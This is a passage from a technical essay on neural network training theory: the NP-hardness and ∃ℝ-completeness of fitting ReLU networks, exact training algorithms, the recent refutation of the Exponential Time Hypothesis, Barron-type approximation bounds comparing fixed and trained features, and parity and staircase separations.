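Bad minima are a problem for gradient descent, but another algorithm might avoid them. Complexity theory studies whether any algorithm can solve every instance of a problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP contains those for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is not. Lance Fortnow gives an example in his post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking that 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than checking every possible group.

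An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem that is also in NP. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026.

In a classic result, Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether a certain three-unit network can classify every data point correctly is NP-complete. The network has two hidden units and one output unit, and each outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether its weighted sum passes a threshold. Boob, Dey and Lan explain in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) that the task amounts to separating two groups of points with two hyperplanes. A linear program can decide whether one hyperplane is enough.

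Fitting ReLUs shows a similar jump in difficulty. For a single ReLU with coefficient 1 to fit the data exactly, its weighted sum w·x + b must equal y wherever y is positive and be at most zero wherever y is zero. These conditions are linear in w and b, so a linear program can find an exact fit or show that none exists. If none exists, finding the smallest squared error is NP-hard, because it requires choosing which points fall on the flat part of the ReLU, and there can be exponentially many choices. With a sum of two ReLUs, even finding an exact fit is NP-hard, since a positive label can come from either unit or from both. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020), by Goel and colleagues, proves both hardness results and compares them with independent ones.

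| Network | Question | Can grow with the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| two threshold units feeding a third | Can it classify every point correctly? | inputs, data | NP-complete |
| one ReLU | Can it fit exactly? | inputs, data | polynomial time |
| one ReLU | Can it reach a given squared error? | inputs, data | NP-hard |
| sum of two ReLUs | Can it fit exactly? | inputs, data | NP-hard |
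| two ReLUs feeding a third | Can it fit exactly? | inputs, data | NP-hard |
| sum of any number of ReLUs, two inputs | Can it fit exactly? | units, data | NP-hard |

Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training is NP-hard even with two inputs. Until then, it was not known whether the difficulty came only from having many inputs. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a data set. The puzzle is to choose which variables are true so that each listed group of three contains exactly one true variable.

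The main building block is a function that Froese and Hertrich call a levee. It is zero except along a straight stripe of the plane, where it rises to 1, stays level and falls back to 0. Four ReLUs can produce it. Froese and Hertrich place data points so that a function with only four break lines can fit them only if it is a levee at one of a few permitted angles. The choice of angle represents a choice in the puzzle. The complete data set has an exact fit with the permitted number of units exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast training algorithm would also solve the puzzle quickly.

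Choosing the size of the network can be hard too. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard, even with one input, to find the fewest hidden units needed to approximate a given function within a set tolerance. This result is about choosing the architecture, not fitting the weights.

### Weights that are hard to write down

Some training problems are probably harder than anything in NP. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to it. This class contains NP, and most experts believe it is larger, because a real solution may be impossible to write down briefly and check. For example, the equation w² = 2 has no solution with finitely many digits.

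Bertschinger and colleagues proved in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) that training is complete for this class, meaning that it is among the class's hardest problems. Their network has two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs. The proof does not work for networks with only one output.

Computers store weights with a limited number of digits. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, therefore require the weights to be fractions whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Training a deep ReLU network is then in NP, because one can check a proposed set of weights quickly, and it is NP-complete. Training can be harder if the activation function is a polynomial such as t², because each layer can double the number of digits. Squaring 3 thirty times, for example, gives a number with about 512 million digits. Doron-Arad and Mossel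 prove that training such deep networks is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Their proof uses an unusual loss that depends on a single binary digit of the output, and they obtain a somewhat weaker result for hinge loss.

### Networks that can be trained exactly

If both the number of inputs and the number of hidden units are fixed, a two-layer ReLU network has a polynomial-time training algorithm. Arora and colleagues found it by dividing the non-convex problem into many convex ones:

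1. For each hidden unit, choose which data points make it active. A flat cut separates these points from the rest, so with d inputs and n data points there are only about n^d possibilities.
2. Choose whether the unit's coefficient is 1 or −1. This loses nothing, because the hidden weights can absorb the coefficient's size.
3. With these choices made, the output at each data point is linear in the hidden weights. Minimise the squared error, with linear constraints that keep each unit active on its chosen points and inactive on the others.
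4. Repeat for every combination of choices and keep the best result.

For the three Edinburgh points and two units, there are 6 ways to divide the points for each unit and 4 combinations of signs, so this takes at most 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 convex problems. Froese and Hertrich give the running time as roughly 2^k·n^(dk) for k units, d inputs and n data points. With ten units, two inputs and 1,000 data points, that is about 10^63, which is far too large to be practical even though the running time is polynomial in the number of data points.

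Brand and colleagues extend this method to networks with several layers and outputs, as long as each hidden unit feeds only one later unit. They published the main results in 2023, and the full version dates from July 2026. The running time is polynomial only when the network's size is fixed, and the exponent grows exponentially with the number of units.

Any other ReLU network takes this form once each unit has a separate copy for every outgoing connection. For example, a network with two hidden layers of ten units and one output becomes a network with hidden layers of 100 and ten units. The larger network can compute every function the original could, and the algorithm can train it to the global minimum. But the copies may end up with different weights, so training the larger network does not solve the original training problem. Whether every deep ReLU network of fixed size has a polynomial-time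 training algorithm is still open.

Linear networks also become difficult to train if some connections are missing. An input's effect on an output is the product of the weights along each path between them, summed over all the paths. When paths share weights, these effects constrain one another through polynomial equations. In a fully connected network, the only constraint is a limit on the rank of the matrix of these effects, but Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that training with arbitrary connections is ∃ℝ-hard, even with three outputs.

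Brand and colleagues identify an exception, which is networks that have what they call an untangling. In an untangling, each input has its own block of units that passes its value on, and each output has its own block that collects values. Whenever a path leads from an input to an output, some connection must run directly from the input's block to the output's block. The weight of that connection can then control that input's effect on that output independently of all the others. Setting the remaining weights to 0 or 1 leaves an ordinary least-squares problem, which is convex. Every linear network with a single output has an untangling. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-hard in general, but takes linear time if the number of hidden units is fixed.

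### Approximate fits and typical data

Most of these hardness results concern the exact minimum, but in practice a nearly optimal fit is usually good enough. Whether approximation makes the problem easier depends on how one measures the error. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to reach a loss at most 1,000 times the lowest possible. If an exact fit exists, the lowest loss is zero, so the algorithm must find an exact fit. As Froese and Hertrich point out, their result therefore rules out every guarantee of this type. This argument does not apply to a guarantee of coming within 0.01 of the lowest loss. They expect their method to give hardness results for some guarantees of that sort too, but leave this open.

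The goal of learning, unlike training, is a small error on new data. If the data can have any distribution and the algorithm must return a network of the prescribed size, learning is hard whenever training is. Learning need not be hard if the algorithm may return a larger network or another kind of model, or if the data come from a favourable distribution.

The worst-case proofs also use very artificial data. Froese and Hertrich place their points so that every good fit encodes the solution of a puzzle, and they allow fewer units than data points. Someone training a network on photographs can add units, accept a small error and stop. NP-hardness is therefore compatible with gradient descent succeeding in practice, as Christof also acknowledges. However, natural-looking data do not guarantee success. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, gradient descent often failed even though the inputs were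 random and an exact fit existed.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP, but it doesn't establish how much more time an algorithm needs. To derive such lower bounds, researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

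In October 2026, OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow explains that the new algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. The results about training depend on several different assumptions, and only some of them relied on ETH:

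| Result about training | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for the NP-hard problems above | P ≠ NP | open |
| With four ReLUs, the power of n in the running time must grow with the number of inputs d | FPT ≠ W[1] | open |
| That power must grow at least in proportion to d | ETH | false |
| No quick check for solutions with exact real weights | NP ≠ ∃ℝ | open |

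FPT and W[1] are classes of problems that have a parameter, such as the number of inputs d. A problem is in FPT if it can be solved in time equal to some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the input's size. Experts believe that W[1]-hard problems are not in FPT. Froese and Hertrich proved, without using ETH, that fitting four ReLUs exactly is W[1]-hard. ETH implies that FPT and W[1] are different, so the refutation of ETH removes one argument for that belief but does not disprove it.

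The failure of ETH removes the support for the third result in the table. That result includes an earlier bound for a single ReLU by Froese and colleagues and the corresponding bound for exact fits by Froese and Hertrich. It was also why Brand and colleagues called their algorithm "essentially optimal" for a single neuron. An algorithm whose running time grows like n^√d is now conceivable. With 100 inputs, that would be n^10 instead of n^100. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and the bounds may still be true because, as Computational Complexity notes, the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false.

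The refutation doesn't provide a faster way to train networks. The hardness proofs turn logic puzzles into training problems, but using the new algorithm would require turning training problems into logic puzzles. Fortnow notes that for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, translation into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm brings no improvement. Even with an efficient translation, the algorithm would not help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

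## How many more functions does a fixed basis need than a learned one?

Suppose training always finds the best weights, however hard that is in practice, so that only the choice and number of features limit the error. With one or two inputs, a well-chosen fixed basis often does about as well as a learned one. With ten inputs, for some targets, each halving of the error takes about 1,000 times as many fixed functions but only four times as many trained units.

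### Counting the functions

A Fourier basis with frequencies up to 10 has 21 functions of one input: a constant, ten cosines and ten sines. For two inputs, the usual basis multiplies every function of one input by every function of the other, giving 441 functions. For six inputs there are 21⁶ = 85,766,121 functions, and for ten inputs about 17 trillion. A polynomial basis grows more slowly if we limit the total degree, but a degree-four basis in 100 inputs still needs the 4.6 million coefficients mentioned earlier.

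A two-layer network with n units and d inputs has (d + 2)n + 1 parameters, including a constant term. With 1,000 units, it has 8,001 parameters for six inputs and 102,001 for a hundred.

These counts don't show that the network fits as well as the fixed basis, since 86 million functions can represent many targets that 1,000 units cannot. A fixed basis can also leave out most of the products if the target rarely has high frequencies in several inputs at once. We could then keep only the products whose frequencies multiply to at most 10, counting a zero as a one, which leaves 70,173 functions for six inputs. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) discusses a selection of this type for targets with bounded mixed derivatives. Its size still grows with a factor of (log n)^(d−1), which Barron considers too large for ten or more inputs.

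A fair comparison fixes a class of targets and asks how well each method does on the worst of them.

### Barron's bound for trained units

Barron's class contains functions built from waves cos(ω·x + b), where ω lists one frequency for each input. The constant C_f adds up the amplitudes of the waves, each multiplied by the length of its ω:

C_f = ∫ |ω|·|f̂(ω)| dω,

where f̂ is the Fourier transform of f. For example, 3cos(2x₁) + 0.5cos(4x₂) has C_f = 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. The slope of f never exceeds C_f.

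If C_f is finite, Barron proves that for every n some network with n sigmoid units has a mean squared error of at most

(2rC_f)²/n

on a ball of radius r. The number of inputs does not affect the power of n. The proof chooses the units at random:

1. Write f(x) − f(0) as a weighted average of waves, rescaled so that none exceeds rC_f in size on the ball.
2. Replace each wave by a staircase. A wave varies in only one direction, so steps along that direction can follow it closely, and a steep sigmoid is almost a step. The heights of the steps in each staircase add up to at most 2rC_f.
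3. The target is now, as nearly as we like, a weighted average of units of height 2rC_f or −2rC_f. Draw n of them at random, with the weights as probabilities, and average them.
4. The expected squared error of this average is the variance of one draw divided by n, which is at most (2rC_f)²/n. At least one set of n units must do as well as the expected value, so a network this good exists.

Opinion polls work for the same reason. A poll's accuracy depends on how many people answer it and hardly at all on the size of the country.

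### The lower bound for every fixed basis

Showing that fixed bases do worse than learned ones requires a bound that holds for every fixed basis, because one that nobody has tried might do better than Fourier series and polynomials. The Kolmogorov n-width is such a bound. Any choice of n fixed functions has a worst-case error, which is its error on the target in the class that it fits worst. The n-width is the smallest worst-case error that any choice of n functions can achieve.

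The simplest case has two targets, the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one fixed direction in the plane. A direction at 45 degrees captures half the squared length of each arrow, and any other direction captures less than half of one of them. Barron's lemma extends this to 2n orthonormal targets and n fixed functions. We can assume the fixed functions are orthonormal too. Each has a squared length of 1, so it adds at most 1 to the total squared length captured from all the targets. The total is at most n, or 1/2 per target on average, so at least one target loses at least half its squared length.

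Suppose the targets are the waves cos(2πk·x) on the unit cube, where k is a list of non-negative whole-number frequencies. With one input, 6 waves have frequency at most 5, but with ten inputs, 3,003 waves have frequencies that add up to at most 5. Any basis of 1,501 functions therefore misses at least half the squared length of one of those 3,003 waves. A network with cosine units could represent that wave with a single unit.

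In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequencies up to m grows like m^d, so n fixed functions can cover frequencies only up to about n^(1/d). A wave in Barron's class can have an amplitude proportional to 1/|ω|, so some target leaves an error of order n^(−1/d). The squared error is of order n^(−2/d), compared with 1/n for trained units.

The table shows what these rates imply for halving the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the mean squared error.

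| Inputs | Trained units multiply by | Fixed functions multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 4 | about 1 million |

Halving the squared error instead takes 2 times as many trained units and 32 times as many fixed functions with ten inputs.

Rates ignore constants, and here the constants matter. On the unit cube, let C be the version of C_f that weights each wave by the largest value of |ω·x| on the cube. The root-mean-square error with trained units is at most 2C/√n. With fixed functions, the worst target has an error of at least C/(4πm), where m is the smallest whole number such that at least 2n waves have frequencies adding up to at most m. For ten inputs this gives:

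| Features | Trained units: error at most | Any fixed basis: worst error at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.020C | 0.010C |
| 1 million | 0.0020C | 0.0053C |
| 100 million | 0.00020C | 0.0031C |

Below about 60,000 features, the two bounds overlap, so they do not show which method is better. Above that, trained units provably do better on the worst target, although a fixed basis may still fit a particular target perfectly.

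### Choosing a few functions from a long list

A third option, between a fixed basis and a trained one, is to fix a long list of functions, called a dictionary, and choose n of them after seeing the target. This is called nonlinear approximation because the sum of two n-term models can have 2n terms.

The sampling argument, which Barron credits to Maurey, works for any dictionary. Suppose every function in the dictionary has a mean square of at most 1, and the absolute values of the target's coefficients add up to at most 1. Then some combination of n of these functions approximates the target with a squared error of at most 1/n, however large the dictionary is.

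If the functions are orthonormal, keeping the n largest coefficients does even better. Let t be the size of the largest coefficient left out. The kept coefficients add up to at least nt, so the omitted ones add up to at most 1 − nt. The squares of the omitted coefficients therefore add up to at most t(1 − nt), which is at most 1/(4n).

For example, suppose we scale the 86 million Fourier functions of six inputs to have mean square 1, and the absolute values of the target's coefficients add up to 1. The best 100 functions for that target leave a squared error of at most 0.0025. If we choose 100 functions before seeing the target, the target may be one of the functions we left out, and the squared error is then 1.

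Jones had already shown that n sinusoids reach the same 1/n rate on a similar class if their frequencies can depend on the target, so Barron's rate does not require sigmoids. Sines and cosines are subject to the n^(−2/d) limit only when we choose them before we know the target.

Choosing functions from a dictionary takes computation and storage. With an orthonormal dictionary, we may have to compute all 86 million coefficients to find the largest, and without orthogonality, finding the best choice is NP-hard. We also need 27 bits to record each function we choose. A network stores the choice in its hidden weights, and its dictionary is the continuous set of all possible units.

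Jones also proved that adding units one at a time, without changing the hidden weights of earlier units, can still achieve the 1/n rate. But each step must find a unit close to the best one, and Barron notes that the error surface for this smaller search still has several minima. Barron knew of no algorithm proven to produce accurate fits for the whole class in time polynomial in the number of inputs. According to *Divergence-free Linearized Neural Networks* (2026), such greedy methods can in many settings also achieve the sharper rates proved since then.

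### Sharper rates

Barron's upper bound leaves room for improvement. Makovoz later obtained a slightly faster rate for certain sigmoids, and others did so for ReLUs. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, then found the best possible exponents for units of the form max(0, t)^k, where k = 0 gives a step and k = 1 a ReLU. Their targets are mixtures of such units with a bounded total weight. For two or more inputs, the root-mean-square errors are of order

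n^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)) with trained units, and

n^(−(2k+1)/(2d)) with the best fixed basis.

With the same number of features, training therefore improves the worst-case error by a factor of about √n, whatever the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the error requires the following increases:

| Units that make up the targets | Trained units multiply by | Fixed functions multiply by |
|---|---|---|
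| steps (k = 0) | 3.5 | about 1 million |
| ReLUs (k = 1) | 2.9 | about 100 |
| squared ReLUs (k = 2) | 2.5 | 16 |

The targets become smoother from row to row, and the fixed basis catches up.

These results concern networks with one hidden layer. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar theory for deeper networks as a major open problem.

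### How large the constant can be

The exponent in Barron's bound does not depend on the number of inputs, d, but C_f can. If C_f doubles with each extra input, the number of units in the bound quadruples each time. Barron warns that C_f is often exponentially large in d, particularly for functions that depend only on the distance from a centre. The Gaussian bump exp(−|x|²/2) is an exception, with C_f at most √d, or 10 for a hundred inputs. If a function varies in only one direction, its C_f does not depend on d. Sums, products and many compositions of functions with moderate C_f also have moderate C_f, which is why Barron expected this class to include many functions in science and engineering.

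The constant also depends on how we extend the target beyond the inputs of interest. For example, the majority function of d bits is 1 if more than half of them are ones. Extending it as a sum of parity functions gives a constant that grows faster than any power of d. But the function is also a step in the number of ones, and if d is odd, we can smooth the step between the two middle counts without changing any output. This gives a constant proportional to d. A single threshold unit computes the function exactly, so a large bound doesn't prove that a network needs many units.

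### Smooth targets

Suppose we know only how many continuous derivatives a target has. With ten inputs, seven are enough to make C_f finite on a bounded region, and Barron's theorem then gives a squared error of order 1/n for the network. But polynomials reach n^(−1.4) on such targets, a better rate than the theorem guarantees for the network.

For targets with s derivatives, networks with one hidden layer can't do fundamentally better than a fixed basis. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) gives n^(−s/d) as the optimal rate for sufficiently smooth ReLU-type units, which is the same rate as for polynomials and Fourier series.

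The hidden weights don't need training in this case. Liu, Mao and Xu (2025), in *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU^k Activation Function*, spread them evenly over a sphere in advance and fit only the coefficients, which is a convex problem. With ReLUs and ten inputs, their error is of order n^(−0.65) on targets with 6.5 derivatives, where a fractional derivative is defined through the decay of the Fourier transform. Trained ReLUs reach the same exponent on Siegel and Xu's class. Random hidden weights do almost as well as evenly spread ones, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the random weights being nearly evenly spread rather than to randomness itself.

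Some fixed bases do worse than the evenly spread ReLUs. With ten inputs, the error of continuous piecewise-linear functions on a regular mesh, a standard tool in engineering, falls only like n^(−0.2), however smooth the target is. Halving that error takes 32 times as many functions, compared with about three times for the ReLUs.

The simplest target that separates trained from fixed ReLUs is a single ReLU in an unknown direction. A trained network needs one unit to represent it. Because of its crease, the target has just under 1.5 derivatives, so with ten inputs the fixed-basis rate n^(−s/d) is roughly n^(−0.15). Siegel and Xu give the same exponent for the best fixed basis.

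With few inputs and a limited range of frequencies, a fixed basis can be impossible to improve on. The 21 Fourier functions of one input represent every combination of frequencies up to 10 exactly, and no basis of 20 functions can do so. Learning the frequencies reduces the number of functions needed only if the target uses few of those frequencies.

### Counting bits instead of features

Counting features or parameters can mislead, because a single real number can hold unlimited information. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an extreme example, the formula

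θ₁·cos(θ₂·cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With only three parameters, it can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as we like. The parameters may need an enormous number of digits.

Mao and Xu therefore count bits. Since m bits can distinguish 2^m functions, the metric entropy of a class is the smallest worst-case error that a list of 2^m functions can achieve. For mixtures of ReLUs with ten inputs, this error is of order m^(−0.65). The exponent is the same for targets with 6.5 derivatives, and polynomials achieve this rate on those targets, up to logarithmic factors. Mao and Xu conclude that rates that seem unaffected by dimension come from small classes of targets, not from a better architecture.

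This explains well why the targets are easy to describe, but it doesn't remove the advantage of trained units. Mao and Xu compare networks on one class with polynomials on another. On mixtures of ReLUs, n fixed functions still cannot beat a rate of n^(−0.15), even if every coefficient has infinitely many digits. The trained network needs only about log n bits per parameter, so its rate hardly changes when we count bits.

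On targets with r derivatives, some deep ReLU networks with N parameters reach an error of order N^(−2r/d), twice the classical exponent. In the construction that Mao and Xu analyse, small changes in the weights can change the output enormously, so they allow a number of bits per parameter that grows like N². When the error is measured against total bits instead of parameters, the exponent falls to 2r/(3d), below the r/d of polynomials. They note that a better construction might raise it, but no method can exceed r/d in bits.

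### Targets that depend on a few directions

Many functions of 100 inputs may depend on only one or two combinations of them. For example, each function of the form (w·x + b)⁴ varies only in the direction w. A network with the activation function t⁴ can represent any one of these functions with one unit, which has 101 hidden weights. But together they span the polynomials of degree four or less, a space of dimension 4,598,126, so a fixed basis needs at least that many functions to represent all of them exactly. If we knew the direction w in advance, the five functions 1, t, t², t³ and t⁴ with t = w·x would be enough.

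Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, proves that networks can adapt to such structure without knowing the directions. The bounds are on prediction error after learning from N examples, so they include error from limited data as well as from approximation. With no assumption about structure, the bound shrinks like N^(−1/(d+3)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of inputs. If the target depends only on s unknown directions, the bound shrinks like N^(−1/(s+3)), and d appears only in a factor of √d. With 100 inputs and two relevant directions, halving the bound takes about 2⁵ = 32 times as many examples, compared with about 2¹⁰³ ≈ 10³¹ times as many when no structure is assumed.

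The result depends on the penalty on the coefficients. Bach starts from all possible units and compares two penalties. Penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values allows the model to put all its weight on a few units, which can point in the relevant directions. Penalising their squares gives a kernel method with a fixed set of features. Spreading a coefficient over many similar units then gives a smaller penalty than concentrating it on one, and in general the resulting space of functions doesn't contain even a single unit. Random features approximate this kernel method, so drawing more of them doesn't remove the limitation.

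Finding the relevant directions can still be difficult. Bach's fitting problem is convex, but it involves infinitely many units, and choosing the best one to add is a non-convex problem. Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm that preserves the improved bounds, and left open whether one exists.

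## Which tasks can be learned with trained features but not with fixed ones?

For the counts in the last section, we assumed that training finds the best weights. It is harder to show that an actual training algorithm succeeds at a task in reasonable time while every fixed basis of reasonable size fails. Researchers have proved this for several tasks in which the inputs follow a known distribution, such as independent random bits. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) proves a version that holds for every input distribution, but only if the fixed features must represent the targets exactly.

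### How much a fixed basis can capture

When bits take the values 1 and −1, a parity function is the product of the bits it involves. Suppose the target is the product of three bits out of 100, and nobody knows which three. There are N = 161,700 possible targets, and they are orthonormal when the bits are uniformly random.

The argument behind Barron's lemma works for any number of orthonormal targets. Together, p fixed features capture at most p units of the targets' total squared length, which is N, so the average squared error over the N targets is at least

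1 − p/N.

With 10,000 features and three-bit parities, the average error is at least 0.93, and predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.

| Bits in the parity | Possible targets | Average error with 10,000 features, at least | Features needed to halve the error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 0 | 2,475 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.93 | 80,850 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 0.997 | about 2 million |
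| 5 | 75,287,520 | 0.9998 | about 38 million |

The bound holds for any features chosen without knowledge of the target, including random ReLUs and the last layer of a network trained on something else. It also applies to kernel methods, even those with infinitely many features, because a kernel method fit to n examples combines only n functions, none of which depends on the labels. Therefore, no kernel method can halve the average error on three-bit parities with fewer than 80,850 examples.

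### Why parities of many bits separate nothing

If the target can be any of the 2^100 parities of 100 bits, the bound for fixed features is extremely large. But these targets are also hard to learn by gradient descent. With squared error, the gradient with respect to one weight depends on the target only through the average of the target times g, where g(x) is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. By Parseval's identity, the squares of these averages, summed over all 2^100 parities, equal the mean square of g. If |g| is at most 1, the typical average is therefore at most 2^−50, or about 10^−15.

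A gradient computed from a million random examples has sampling noise of about 0.001, which hides a signal of that size. The network's weights then change in almost the same way whichever parity is the target. The gradient contains almost no information about the target, as with the sine waves in Takhanov's result.

Gaussian elimination can learn parities easily because each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2. It finds the right bits from little more than 100 examples. Barzilai notes that specially designed networks can imitate Gaussian elimination during training, but that researchers strongly believe networks used in practice cannot learn parities efficiently. Parities of many bits are therefore hard for ordinary training as well as for fixed features.

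### Sparse parities and staircases

Training can have an advantage if the target depends on only a few bits and those bits can be identified from the data. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, and the target is still the product of three unknown bits. The target's covariance with each of these three bits is 0.19, and its covariance with every other bit is zero. About 2,000 examples are enough to tell the two groups apart almost every time.

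A gradient step computes these covariances. If a hidden unit has zero hidden weights and a positive bias, and the network outputs the average label, the gradient with respect to each hidden weight is proportional to the covariance between the target and that weight's bit. With enough examples, one step gives the unit three equal weights on the relevant bits and nearly zero weights on the other 97. Its weighted sum then depends on x1 + x2 + x3. This sum can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, where the target is −1, 1, −1 and 1 respectively. A constant and three ReLUs in this direction, with different biases, can match all four values, and finding their coefficients is a convex problem.

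The biased bits do not help fixed features much. Each target contains the product of (xi − 1/2) over its three bits. These products have a mean square of 27/64 and are orthogonal for different triples, so 10,000 fixed features still leave an average squared error of at least 0.39.

On uniformly random bits, the same approach needs far more data. All the covariances are zero, so a unit that is always active gets no signal. A unit that is active only when at least 56 of the 100 bits are 1 gets a signal of only 0.0024 for the relevant bits, and finding them takes about two million examples. In general, for parities of k bits out of d, the number of examples for this step grows roughly like d^(k−1). A kernel method may need fewer examples, so the advantage of training here is mainly that the network still needs only a few units.

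In a staircase function, easy terms lead to harder ones. An example is

f(x) = x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3,

where the three bits can be any of the 100 in any order. Suppose the bits are uniformly random again.

1. A unit that is always active has a correlation of 1 between f and x1, and zero for all the other bits. Its weight on x1 therefore grows.
2. Once the unit is active only when x1 = 1, the signal for x2 is 1/2.
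3. Once it is active only when x1 and x2 are both 1, the signal for x3 is 1/4.

None of these signals shrinks as the number of irrelevant bits grows. A fixed basis cannot proceed in stages like this. Every target contains a three-bit parity, so the lower bound of 0.93 for 10,000 fixed features still applies.

Barzilai cites proofs that trained features have a computational advantage over fixed ones for both sparse parities and staircases. This advantage seems to require some signal at the start of training. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) show in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* that, under certain conditions, gradient descent can reach a small error only if a related fixed-feature method does better than random guessing. That method's features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. These features are a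 poor basis for a whole staircase, but they are enough to detect its first step.

### Targets that depend on one direction

Random features can fail even when the target is a single ReLU. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) considers d inputs drawn from independent standard normal distributions and the target max(0, w·x + b), where w has length d³. The r features can come from any distribution that does not depend on the target, including deep networks with random weights, as long as their typical size is not exponential in d.

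For some w and b, the following then holds with high probability. If a weighted sum of the features has a mean squared error of at most 1/50, the number of features times the largest coefficient is at least

exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

where c is a positive constant. So either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must grow exponentially. If the features apply fixed functions to random projections of the input, as a network with a random first layer does, the result holds for every direction of w.

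The proof builds a zigzag wave out of about 6d² ReLUs that all point in the same direction. On average over directions, such waves have an exponentially small correlation with any fixed function, much as parities do. If the features could approximate every ReLU in the wave, they could also approximate the wave, so they must fail on at least one of the ReLUs. Gradient methods, by contrast, can learn a single ReLU from normally distributed inputs, although the existing proofs usually cover only ReLUs without b.

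The theorem applies only to very accurate fits. With 100 inputs, the magnitude of w·x is typically about a million, while a mean squared error of 1/50 corresponds to a typical error of 0.14. The theorem also doesn't rule out fits that use a few features with enormous coefficients, though Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that these would fail too.

Fixed features can also fail when only low accuracy is required. Take the target (t³ − 3t)/√6, which has mean square 1, where t = w·x and w is an unknown direction of length 1. In 100 dimensions, the targets for all possible w span a 171,700-dimensional space, and any 10,000 fixed features leave an average squared error of at least 0.91. A network whose hidden weights are aligned with w needs only a handful of units to approximate the cubic. Barzilai cites several proofs that training has a computational advantage on Gaussian inputs when the target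 depends on one or a few directions.

### When the input distribution can be anything

All of these results depend on the input distribution. For example, balancing the bits removes the covariance of 0.19 that made sparse parities easy. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, point out that inputs in real applications are rarely close to Gaussian. In distribution-free learning, the same algorithm with the same settings must reach a small error for every target in a class under every input distribution.

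The matching measure for fixed features is dimension complexity. This is the smallest number p of fixed features φ1, ..., φp such that every function f in the class, with values 1 and −1, has coefficients for which

f(x) = sign(c1·φ1(x) + ... + cp·φp(x))

at every input x. A rule that is correct at every input is correct under every distribution, and if the features are easy to compute, efficient algorithms can learn suitable coefficients from examples.

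Matching signs can take far fewer features than matching values. For example, the 1,000 rules of the form "x is greater than θ" on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, with θ = 0.5, 1.5, ..., 999.5, are linearly independent, so representing their values exactly takes 1,000 features. Matching their signs takes only two, 1 and x, because x − θ has the right sign. A lower bound on squared error therefore does not automatically give a lower bound on dimension complexity, the number of features needed to match signs. Parities on d bits are hard by both measures. Barzilai gives their dimension complexity as 2^Ω(d), meaning the exponent is at least a constant times d.

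### Learning from averages

Researchers often study gradient descent through a simplified model called statistical-query learning, in which the algorithm receives averages over the data instead of individual examples. For each query, the algorithm chooses a function of the input and the label with values between −1 and 1, such as x5 times the label. It then receives the function's average over the data, with an error of at most τ. An adversary can choose any error within this tolerance.

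A gradient is also an average over the data, and *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions* (2024) describes gradient computations as a special case of statistical queries. Gaussian elimination can't be done with statistical queries because it needs the exact labels of individual examples. The number of queries and the tolerance are therefore a useful guide to what gradient training can do, although the sampling errors in real training are random rather than worst-case.

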